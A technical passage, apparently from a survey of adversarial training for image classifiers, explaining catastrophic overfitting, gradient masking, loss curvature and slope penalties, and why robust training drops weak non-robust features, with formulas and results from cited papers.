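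They suggested that the cause was a lack of variety in the training attacks. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ (or leaves it alone where the gradient is zero), so the network may become robust only to changes of those sizes. To support this, they ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that more of the attack's pixel changes lay between zero and the limit.

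Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained with ten-step PGD but set every component of each perturbation to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Variety in the perturbations made no difference as long as the attack found a harmful combination of these extreme values.

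In their view, the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. If $\alpha$ is the step size and $d$ the number of pixel values, the expected L2 length after a random start is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ levels and $\alpha = 10$, this comes to about $7\sqrt{d}$, whereas plain FGSM always gives $8\sqrt{d}$. The straight-line approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore tried plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no random start. It reached 45.35% robust accuracy, and the random-start version reached 45.60%, both with early stopping.

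### What happens to nearby gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close to linear the loss is within the perturbation budget by comparing its gradient at an image with its gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients.

In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within the same epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the gradients at neighbouring points went from almost parallel to almost perpendicular.

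To see what could cause this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion shrank the network to a single layer of four filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), and it collapsed in the same way. One of the filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known for amplifying fine noise. A little random noise switched on nearly half of this filter's units, most of which had been off for the clean image. The gradient depends on which units are on, so it was very different for the clean and noisy images. When they set the filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

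In this small network, a change in what the network detects hid the gradient, so masking and new features are not always rival explanations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify the filters responsible in deep networks, so the finding may not apply to them.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

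where $\eta$ is a random perturbation drawn uniformly from the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and does not depend on their lengths, so it discourages bending without directly making the loss less steep.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The attack on each network used the same perturbation budget as its training.

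| Training method | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The random start only postpones the collapse to larger budgets. GradAlign prevents it at both budgets, which is good evidence that the collapse depends on the loss surface bending within the budget. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign network kept 44.54% accuracy at 8 levels, a normal drop for a network whose gradients work.

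Two-step PGD also fails at 16 levels. Its standard deviation there was 14 points, larger than its mean, because some runs collapsed and others didn't. So taking more than one step doesn't by itself prevent collapse, and larger budgets need more steps. Whether training collapses also depends on the data, since plain FGSM training on ImageNet didn't collapse at 2, 4 or 6 levels.

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it has to differentiate a gradient. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified the method in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* by aligning the class scores at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then dropped the alignment and kept only the random noise on the image. They report that this is also enough to avoid the collapse, so gradients can stay aligned without an explicit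 penalty.

### Why training reaches the degenerate minimum

The existence of a degenerate minimum doesn't explain why training reaches it. Each weight update holds the perturbation fixed, so it doesn't directly reward the network for producing a misleading gradient. The collapse also isn't specific to FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reproduced it with a different one-step attack and described it as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training.

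*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even before the collapse, the single-step attack lowers the loss on a few training images when it should raise it. Penalizing these examples prevented the collapse with little extra computation, which suggests that they contribute to it.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer whenever it appears. In this account, the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger. This resembles label leaking, and it would explain why FGSM accuracy can rise so sharply. The 86.7% accuracy is far higher than a robust network achieves at that budget.

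Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the weights by training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saving both the current weights and a running average of past weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the current weights' accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

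Pan then measured the loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level. After the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness along the same path. He concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't push them back.

This account describes the collapse better than it explains it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double at the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly constant loss under the training attack. Pan also concedes that the drift has a persistent bias in plain FGSM training, where he made his measurements. Something must therefore push the weights in that direction, and a flat training loss doesn't explain what it is.

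When he tracked training more closely, he did find a warning sign. Over the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Images with the smallest gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one tended to lose their robustness first. He also found that a weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse entirely. Measured accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing against ten-step PGD.

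Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy against PGD drops sharply. This doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well, so he applied it to a single-step method that also penalizes differences between clean and perturbed scores. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. The four runs with it all avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Other recent methods adjust the attack's step size during training or reuse perturbations from earlier in the run, according to the survey in *SORA* (2026).

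### Label smoothing

A network can also hide its gradients because of the targets it trains on. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct class to 1. Label smoothing sets it to $1-s$ and divides the remaining $s$ equally among the other $K-1$ classes. The network meets these targets exactly when the correct score exceeds every other score by

$$z_y - z_i = \ln\frac{(1-s)(K-1)}{s}$$

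With ten classes and $s = 0.1$, the gap is about 4.4. A wider gap always lowers the loss without smoothing, but with smoothing the loss rises again if the gap becomes too wide, so training favours the same gap at every image. If the network also holds all its gaps constant around an image, the input gradient there is zero, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between scores. The network is robust at that image if the gaps stay constant throughout the perturbation budget, but its gradients are masked if the gaps stay constant only very close to the image.

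The evidence suggests that label smoothing on its own mostly produces short plateaus. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) broke smoothed networks with larger steps, repeated restarts and different starting points, all of which help an attack leave a flat region. It concluded that smoothing brings no real or stable robustness. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found that turning off smoothing, dropout or both raised their network's accuracy on adversarial images by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

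Label smoothing can mislead when combined with adversarial training, because part of the measured robustness may be real. To show this, *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately built a masked defence, Mask-AT, from single-step FGSM training, a larger random start and label smoothing. Much of its apparent robustness came from gradient masking close to the training images. The same paper cites evidence that moderate smoothing helps adversarial training and too much hurts it, and notes that leading methods had begun to use more. But a defence can use smoothing and still be robust. Pan's method uses smoothed labels, and its 50.45% was measured with AutoAttack.

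### A hard case: thresholds on MNIST

It is hard to say whether multi-step adversarial training on MNIST hides gradients. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues examined the first layer of their PGD-trained network and found filters that threshold individual pixels, responding to whether a pixel is dark or light and largely ignoring its exact shade.

This works because MNIST images are almost black and white. Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average image over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 or lower a white one to at least 0.7. A threshold at 0.5 still turns the first into 0 and the second into 1, so the attacker can change the thresholded value of only the 6% of pixels in between.

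Tramèr and colleagues then applied such a threshold by hand to the inputs of a network that had no adversarial training. The network's error under an iterative attack was at most 11.4%, similar to the PGD-trained network's. Gradient attacks are a poor test of a threshold because its slope is zero almost everywhere, but the pixel count doesn't depend on gradients.

The protection is narrow, as Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The network of Mądry and colleagues was weak against perturbations measured differently from those used in training, and they judged MNIST to be far from solved. Thresholds help explain this weakness. An L2 budget of 1.5 lets an attacker move nine black pixels to the threshold at 0.5, which the L∞ budget of 0.3 forbids. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, which the L∞ budget allows, has an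 L2 length of 8.4 but need not move any black or white pixel across the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues got past both the hand-made threshold and the PGD-trained network by rotating each digit by 20° before the iterative attack, which left 65% accuracy. Flipping five random pixels as well brought accuracy below 50%.

Thresholding changes the features the network uses, because the output no longer depends on small differences in shade. It also removes the gradient for most pixels. For black and white pixels this isn't masking, because no permitted change to them gets through the threshold. Croce and Hein did find that random search beat gradient attacks on this network by two points. That small part of the apparent robustness was masking, and the rest is real for L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3.

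This case is a poor model for other data, though, because natural photographs are full of intermediate shades. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no similarly simple filter for ImageNet. A PGD-trained network's robustness on CIFAR-10 must come from something other than a threshold on each pixel.

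## How the loss around an input becomes flatter

A PGD-trained network may be robust on photographs because its loss is flatter around each input. To second order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by a slope term, $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, plus a curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$. If flatness explains the robustness, adversarial training should shrink both terms.

### The worst case to first order

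Leave curvature aside for the moment. Under an L∞ budget the attacker chooses each $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so

$$\delta \cdot \nabla_x L = \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

FGSM reaches this maximum exactly. Under an L2 budget, the best attack moves along the gradient, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ to first order. Under an L1 budget, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the pixel whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. In general, a budget of $\varepsilon$ in the $p$-norm allows a first-order rise of $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q$, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm and $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

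Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, put this worst case back into the min-max problem and got

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_q\right]$$

For small $\varepsilon$, adversarial training is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. This penalty predates the discovery of adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced a squared version, called double backpropagation, in the early 1990s, as *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recounts.

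Suppose a network with two classes gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.9, and an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels ($\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$). The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, and the predicted label flips when the loss passes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the gradient has an L1 norm of 20, the attacker can raise the loss by about 0.63, which lowers the probability to 0.48 and flips the label. If the norm is 2, the loss rises by about 0.06 and the probability only falls to 0.85.

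In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested how far the approximation holds. They trained copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, some with gradient penalties and some with single-step or seven-step adversarial training, and varied the strength of each method. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, the networks from all the methods fell on nearly the same curve. Gradient penalties also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as PGD training.

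The match is striking, but the test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 brightness levels. A straight line approximates the loss much better over 1.3 levels than over 8. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the flattening only partly carries over to new images. As training went on, gradient norms fell on training images but rose on test images.

### A small gradient is not a masked one

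A small slope at the image rules out masking only if it also predicts the loss across the whole budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the worst error of that prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

Adding and subtracting the linear term then gives, for every perturbation in the budget,

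$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\le\; |\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

If the slope and $\gamma$ are both small, no perturbation can raise the loss much, however the attacker finds it. A network with masked gradients can have a small slope, but then its $\gamma$ is large.

Qin and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ for CIFAR-10 networks that they had adversarially trained with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was of the order of 10, a large error given that a network guessing uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. With four or more steps, it was of the order of 0.1. Robust accuracy rose at the same point, from 0.0% with one or two steps to 45.91% with four. Once the loss was nearly linear, strengthening the training attack to sixteen steps raised robust accuracy only to 46.14%.

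Estimating $\gamma$ requires a search (50 PGD steps in this case), which can miss the worst point, so a small measured $\gamma$ is evidence against masking but doesn't prove its absence. A proof requires a bound that holds everywhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such a bound for the whole network from bounds on its layers, and uses it to certify a distance within which the label cannot change.

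### The scaling trap

Another weakness of gradient size as a measure of robustness is that multiplying all the scores by a constant $k$ changes the gradient of the loss without moving the decision boundary.

With two classes and a score gap $g$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-kg})$, and

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_1 = \frac{k}{1+e^{kg}}\,\|\nabla_x g\|_1$$

If $g = 2$ and $\|\nabla_x g\|_1 = 100$, the boundary is, to first order, $2/100 = 0.02$ away in L∞ distance, or about 5 brightness levels.

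| Scale $k$ | Loss at the image | L1 norm of the loss gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 5 levels |
| 1 | 0.13 | 11.9 | 5 levels |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 | 5 levels |

An attacker with a budget of 8 levels succeeds in all three cases. Shrinking the scores makes the loss look flatter, but the loss then starts so close to 0.69 that a rise of less than 0.1 is enough for the attack to succeed. Enlarging the scores makes the gradient vanish, which is the accidental masking that Croce and Hein designed their rescaled loss to avoid. Dividing the gap by the L1 norm of its gradient, $g/\|\nabla_x g\|_1$, removes the effect of scaling because the constant $k$ cancels.

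Measurements on real networks show something like the bottom row. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared the gradients of published ImageNet networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average L1 norm of 3,013, against 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a newer transformer-based design, the norms were 3,892 and 37. But on the 0.25% of images where ten-step PGD failed against the ordinary ResNet-50, the average norm was only 0.03, far below that of any robust network in the comparison. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Extremely confident scores would produce this pattern.

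Curvature has the same problem, because multiplying a function by a constant also multiplies its second derivatives. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides curvature by the length of the gradient. This distinguishes low-curvature networks with steep gradients, which are not robust, from those with shallow gradients, which are robust.

Much of the literature on "flat" losses is about how the loss changes when the weights move while the input stays fixed. That kind of flatness can also be misleading. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) points out that one can rewrite a network's weights without changing any output and still change its measured flatness. Flatness in the weights is not a substitute for flatness around an input either. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) warns that flatness of the clean loss in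 the weights can't be expected to track robustness.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues directly measured the curvature of the loss around the input. They took ordinary ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on adversarial examples. Because fine-tuning started from the ordinary networks' weights, they could isolate what the adversarial examples changed.

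The eigenvalues of $H$ give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, 3,072 of them for these images. Computing $H$ at a single point would have been uninformative. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, so their scores are made of flat pieces with creases between them and have zero curvature almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a finite distance $h$ apart instead:

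$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones, on average over 100 test images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4 levels, accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. Accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single step, rose from 38.0% to 61.0%, only four points above the PGD figure. One step was now nearly as effective as twenty, as one would expect when the loss is nearly linear.

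They also worked out how much curvature should matter. Let $t$ be the loss at which the label changes, $c = t - L(x)$ the distance still to climb, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If the second-order expansion holds, the shortest perturbation $r^*$ that changes the label satisfies

$$\|r^*\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2}}-1\right)$$

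With $c$ and the gradient length both equal to 1, the bound is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 at $\nu = 4$, and 0.33 at $\nu = 12$. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the most curved direction. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the average cosine similarity between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

The alignment also suggests why penalizing the slope might lower the curvature. Lyu and colleagues' derivation replaces $H$ with $\nabla_x L\,\nabla_x L^\top$, a rough approximation in which the loss curves only along the gradient, with curvature $\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$. A cosine of 0.90 is at least consistent with this approximation for robust networks, but it looks poor for ordinary ones.

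Robust networks are more linear, even though Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. The two findings are compatible because their argument depends on a steep slope, and a linear function with a gentle slope changes little when the input changes slightly.

### Flattening the loss without adversarial training

A drop in curvature might still be a by-product of whatever makes the network robust. To find out, several groups penalized slope or curvature directly and compared the resulting networks with adversarially trained ones. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under attack. This depends on the predicted labels and not the size of the loss, so a network can't do well just by shrinking its output scores.

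| Penalty and source | Network and data | Budget | With the penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Curvature, same source | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| Curvature, retrained by Qin and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 45.5% | 49.8% |
| Non-linearity and slope, Qin and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 52.8% | 49.8% |
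| Non-linearity and slope, same source | ResNet-152, ImageNet | 4 levels | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| Slope, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ResNet-50 with ReLU, ImageNet | 4 levels | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Slope, same source | ResNet-50 with GeLU, ImageNet | 4 levels | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| Slope, same source | Swin-B, ImageNet | 4 levels | 51.6% | 56.1% |

The attacks differ between sources, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

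The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, CURE, is

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is a unit vector along the signs of the gradient. (Unlike GradAlign, it also penalizes a difference in length.) Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with it took a ResNet-18 from 0.0% to 36.3%. Masking doesn't explain this. For the wide network, a hundred PGD steps gave 41.1%, almost the same as twenty, and an attack without gradients did worse than PGD, leaving 44.5%. The authors took the result to mean that lower curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. They described it as on a par with adversarial training, which is generous for a gap of four to seven points. They suspected effects beyond second order, or badly chosen settings, and the gap was still four points when Qin and colleagues retrained both methods.

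Qin and colleagues got further with a penalty built from their own bound:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta^*\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the perturbation where the linear prediction has the largest error, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues needed only two search steps per update, compared with 30 for their adversarially trained network, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The penalized networks' accuracy also fell less under stronger attacks. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, accuracy was 2.2 points lower under the strongest attack than under a weak one for the penalized network, and 5.6 points lower for the adversarially trained one. Qin and colleagues suggested that standard adversarial training may still hide the network's gradients a little.

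In one variant they dropped the slope term and penalized $\gamma$ alone. Robust accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, though it fell from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. This is surprising at first, because a steep straight line has $\gamma = 0$. But cross-entropy is itself a curved function of the scores, so if the scores change steeply, the loss generally bends even when the scores follow a straight line. Qin and colleagues showed that, apart from an approximation error,

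$$|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{p_y}}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. For a correctly and confidently classified image, a nearly linear cross-entropy loss must therefore be nearly flat as well.

How independent is this test? Their penalty needs a search inside the budget at every update, and it lowers the loss at the point that the search finds if the loss there is above the linear prediction. That is close to adversarial training under another name. It can also fail in the same way. With a single search step and no slope term, the network had 1.6% robust accuracy. Later versions move further from a search for the worst case. ELLE, a 2024 method that *SORA* describes, draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the budget, picks a random point $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$ between them, and penalizes

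$$\left|L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b)\right|^2$$

This method needs three evaluations of the loss and no input gradient. It prevents catastrophic overfitting, even with large budgets and long training, but it is used in addition to adversarial training.

### Penalizing the slope at clean images only

The penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is a much cleaner test because the network is never trained on perturbed images. They added the L1 norm of the gradient at each training image to the loss, as in the first-order formula. On Swin-B, this reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation, and clean accuracy was slightly higher (77.8% compared with 77.2%).

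Earlier attempts had mostly produced disappointing results. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) reported that the penalty was ineffective when applied only at the training points, and got better results by also penalizing the gradient at FGSM examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the activation function. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 with the same penalty, one using ReLU and the other GeLU, a similar function without the sharp corner. Robust accuracy was 6.8% with ReLU and 30.0% with GeLU. Under adversarial training, the same change raised robust accuracy by one percentage point.

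The ReLU network seems to have failed because the optimizer couldn't minimize the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give the same explanation. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the creases, so following the penalty's derivative need not reduce the penalty. Masking, in which the slope is small at each image and steep just past the nearest crease, is a less likely explanation because it would have preserved clean accuracy, which was only 16.9% with ReLU. Finlay (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided differentiating the gradient by estimating its size from the difference between two nearby losses, and reported results competitive with adversarial training. Smooth units may help adversarial training too. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature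 largely prevent the loss of robustness that otherwise sets in late in training.

As the first-order argument predicts, the penalty works best for small perturbations. On Swin-B it trailed adversarial training by 0.4 points at a budget of 1 level, 1.2 at 2 levels and 4.5 at 4 levels. The gap kept growing at larger budgets but stayed below 10 points up to 32 levels. (The adversarially trained network was trained at 4 levels, so one trained for smaller budgets might have had a larger lead at those budgets.) *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports the same limit for a different penalty, which applies to a network's response along a few sensitive directions. For inputs with 784 dimensions, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the adversarial effect, but multi-step adversarial training was substantially better at large budgets.

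### Cause, consequence or redescription

Many papers report that flatness and robustness rise together, but this correlation does little to show whether one causes the other. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, finds a flatter loss and smaller dominant eigenvalues in its more robust networks, and infers that the flatness improved the robustness. The same pattern would appear if something else caused both.

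"Flat" can mean two things. One is that the loss stays close to its value at the image for every perturbation within the budget. A network that is accurate and flat in this sense has a low worst-case loss by definition, so this kind of flatness restates the goal of adversarial training and can't explain why the network is robust.

The slope at the image, by contrast, is measured at a single point, and its definition guarantees nothing about points 4 brightness levels away. Yet penalizing this slope on clean images alone recovers most of the robustness of adversarial training. Flatness in this narrower sense is therefore a cause of robustness in networks smooth enough to train this way. It is only part of the cause, since the adversarially trained Swin-B was 3.6 points more robust than the most robust of the penalized networks, even though its average gradient was slightly larger.

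The experiments can't hold the network's features fixed while the loss flattens. A gradient penalty acts on the weights, and training can shrink the gradient in any way, including by dropping the patterns that an attacker would exploit. There are signs that this happens. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalized only the size of the gradient, yet the gradient came to correlate with the edges in the image as strongly as it does after adversarial training (0.57, compared with −0.44 in the ordinary network). When they instead rewarded gradients for following edges, with no penalty on size, robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.0%. A flat loss explains why the attacker fails, but not which patterns the network had to stop using for the loss to flatten.

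## Which input features the network keeps and drops

To work out which patterns a network stopped using, it helps to make the distinction between robust and non-robust input features exact. Ilyas and colleagues do this for problems with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. They rescale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and call it useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

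$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is robust if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push this average below zero, making the feature evidence against the correct label.

Ordinary training rewards a feature only for helping to predict the label. Adversarial training computes the loss after the perturbation, so a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss, and the network should rely on it less. This can be derived exactly for a linear classifier.

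### Why many small weights become costly

A linear classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts its sign. Multiplying by the label gives a signed score, $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The worst L∞ perturbation lowers this score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, because it shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. The usual losses only rise as the signed score falls, so the same perturbation also gives the highest loss:

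$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(y(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)\big) = \ell\big(y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

For a linear model, adversarial training is ordinary training with the same amount subtracted from every signed score, so it doesn't require running an attack.

The weight on pixel $i$ raises the average signed score by $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$ and the handicap by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a pixel is therefore worth using only if $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|$ is at least roughly $\varepsilon$. Making the weight smaller doesn't help, because both increases shrink in proportion.

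This differs from the penalty on squared weights that ordinary training often includes. If weights that add up to 1 are spread evenly over 900 pixels, their squares add up to 1/900, whereas a single weight of 1 gives a sum of 1. The squared penalty therefore strongly favours spreading the weight, but the handicap the attacker imposes is $\varepsilon$ in both cases.

### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

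Tsipras and colleagues built a small model of this choice. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. For example, there might be 900 weak features with $\eta = 0.1$.

A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{900} = 0.033$. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is clearly more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

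Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. Shifting each weak feature by that much against the label moves the mean of their average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, which is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the average's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so it still predicts the label correctly 95% of the time.

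By the definitions above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.9, which the attack lowers to 0.7. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, is more useful, at 0.95, but it is non-robust because the attack lowers its usefulness to −0.95.

A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid the problem. After the attack, the weak features are distributed exactly as they normally are for the opposite class. An attacked input with a correct strong feature therefore looks the same as a clean input of the opposite class with a wrong strong feature. Any classifier that gets the second kind right must get the first kind wrong, and the first kind is 19 times as common (95% compared with 5%). Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ in this case. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust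 accuracy. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% on both, which is the highest robust accuracy the bound allows at 95% clean accuracy.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution. A positive weight $w_i$ on a weak feature adds $0.1w_i$ to the average signed score, but the attack subtracts $0.2w_i$, so setting the weight to zero can only help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the optimum gives no weight to any weak feature. They also proved that ordinary training relies on the weak features, although that proof requires slightly stronger features, with a mean of at least 0.133 when there are 900 of them.

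A linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens showed the same pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one, so in this simple case, choosing the features was enough to produce the robustness.

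Features need not be dropped completely, though. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model in which the two classes are normal distributions with opposite means and the attacker has an L2 budget. An ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance $\sigma^2$, so a feature with little spread gets a large weight. For small budgets, and under a slightly relaxed version of the attack, robust training learns the same means but replaces each variance with

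$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4}$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. If $1/\lambda = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weight on the first feature falls by 16%, and the weight on the second by 93%. The classifier still uses the fragile feature, but far less.

### Signs of dropped features in photographs

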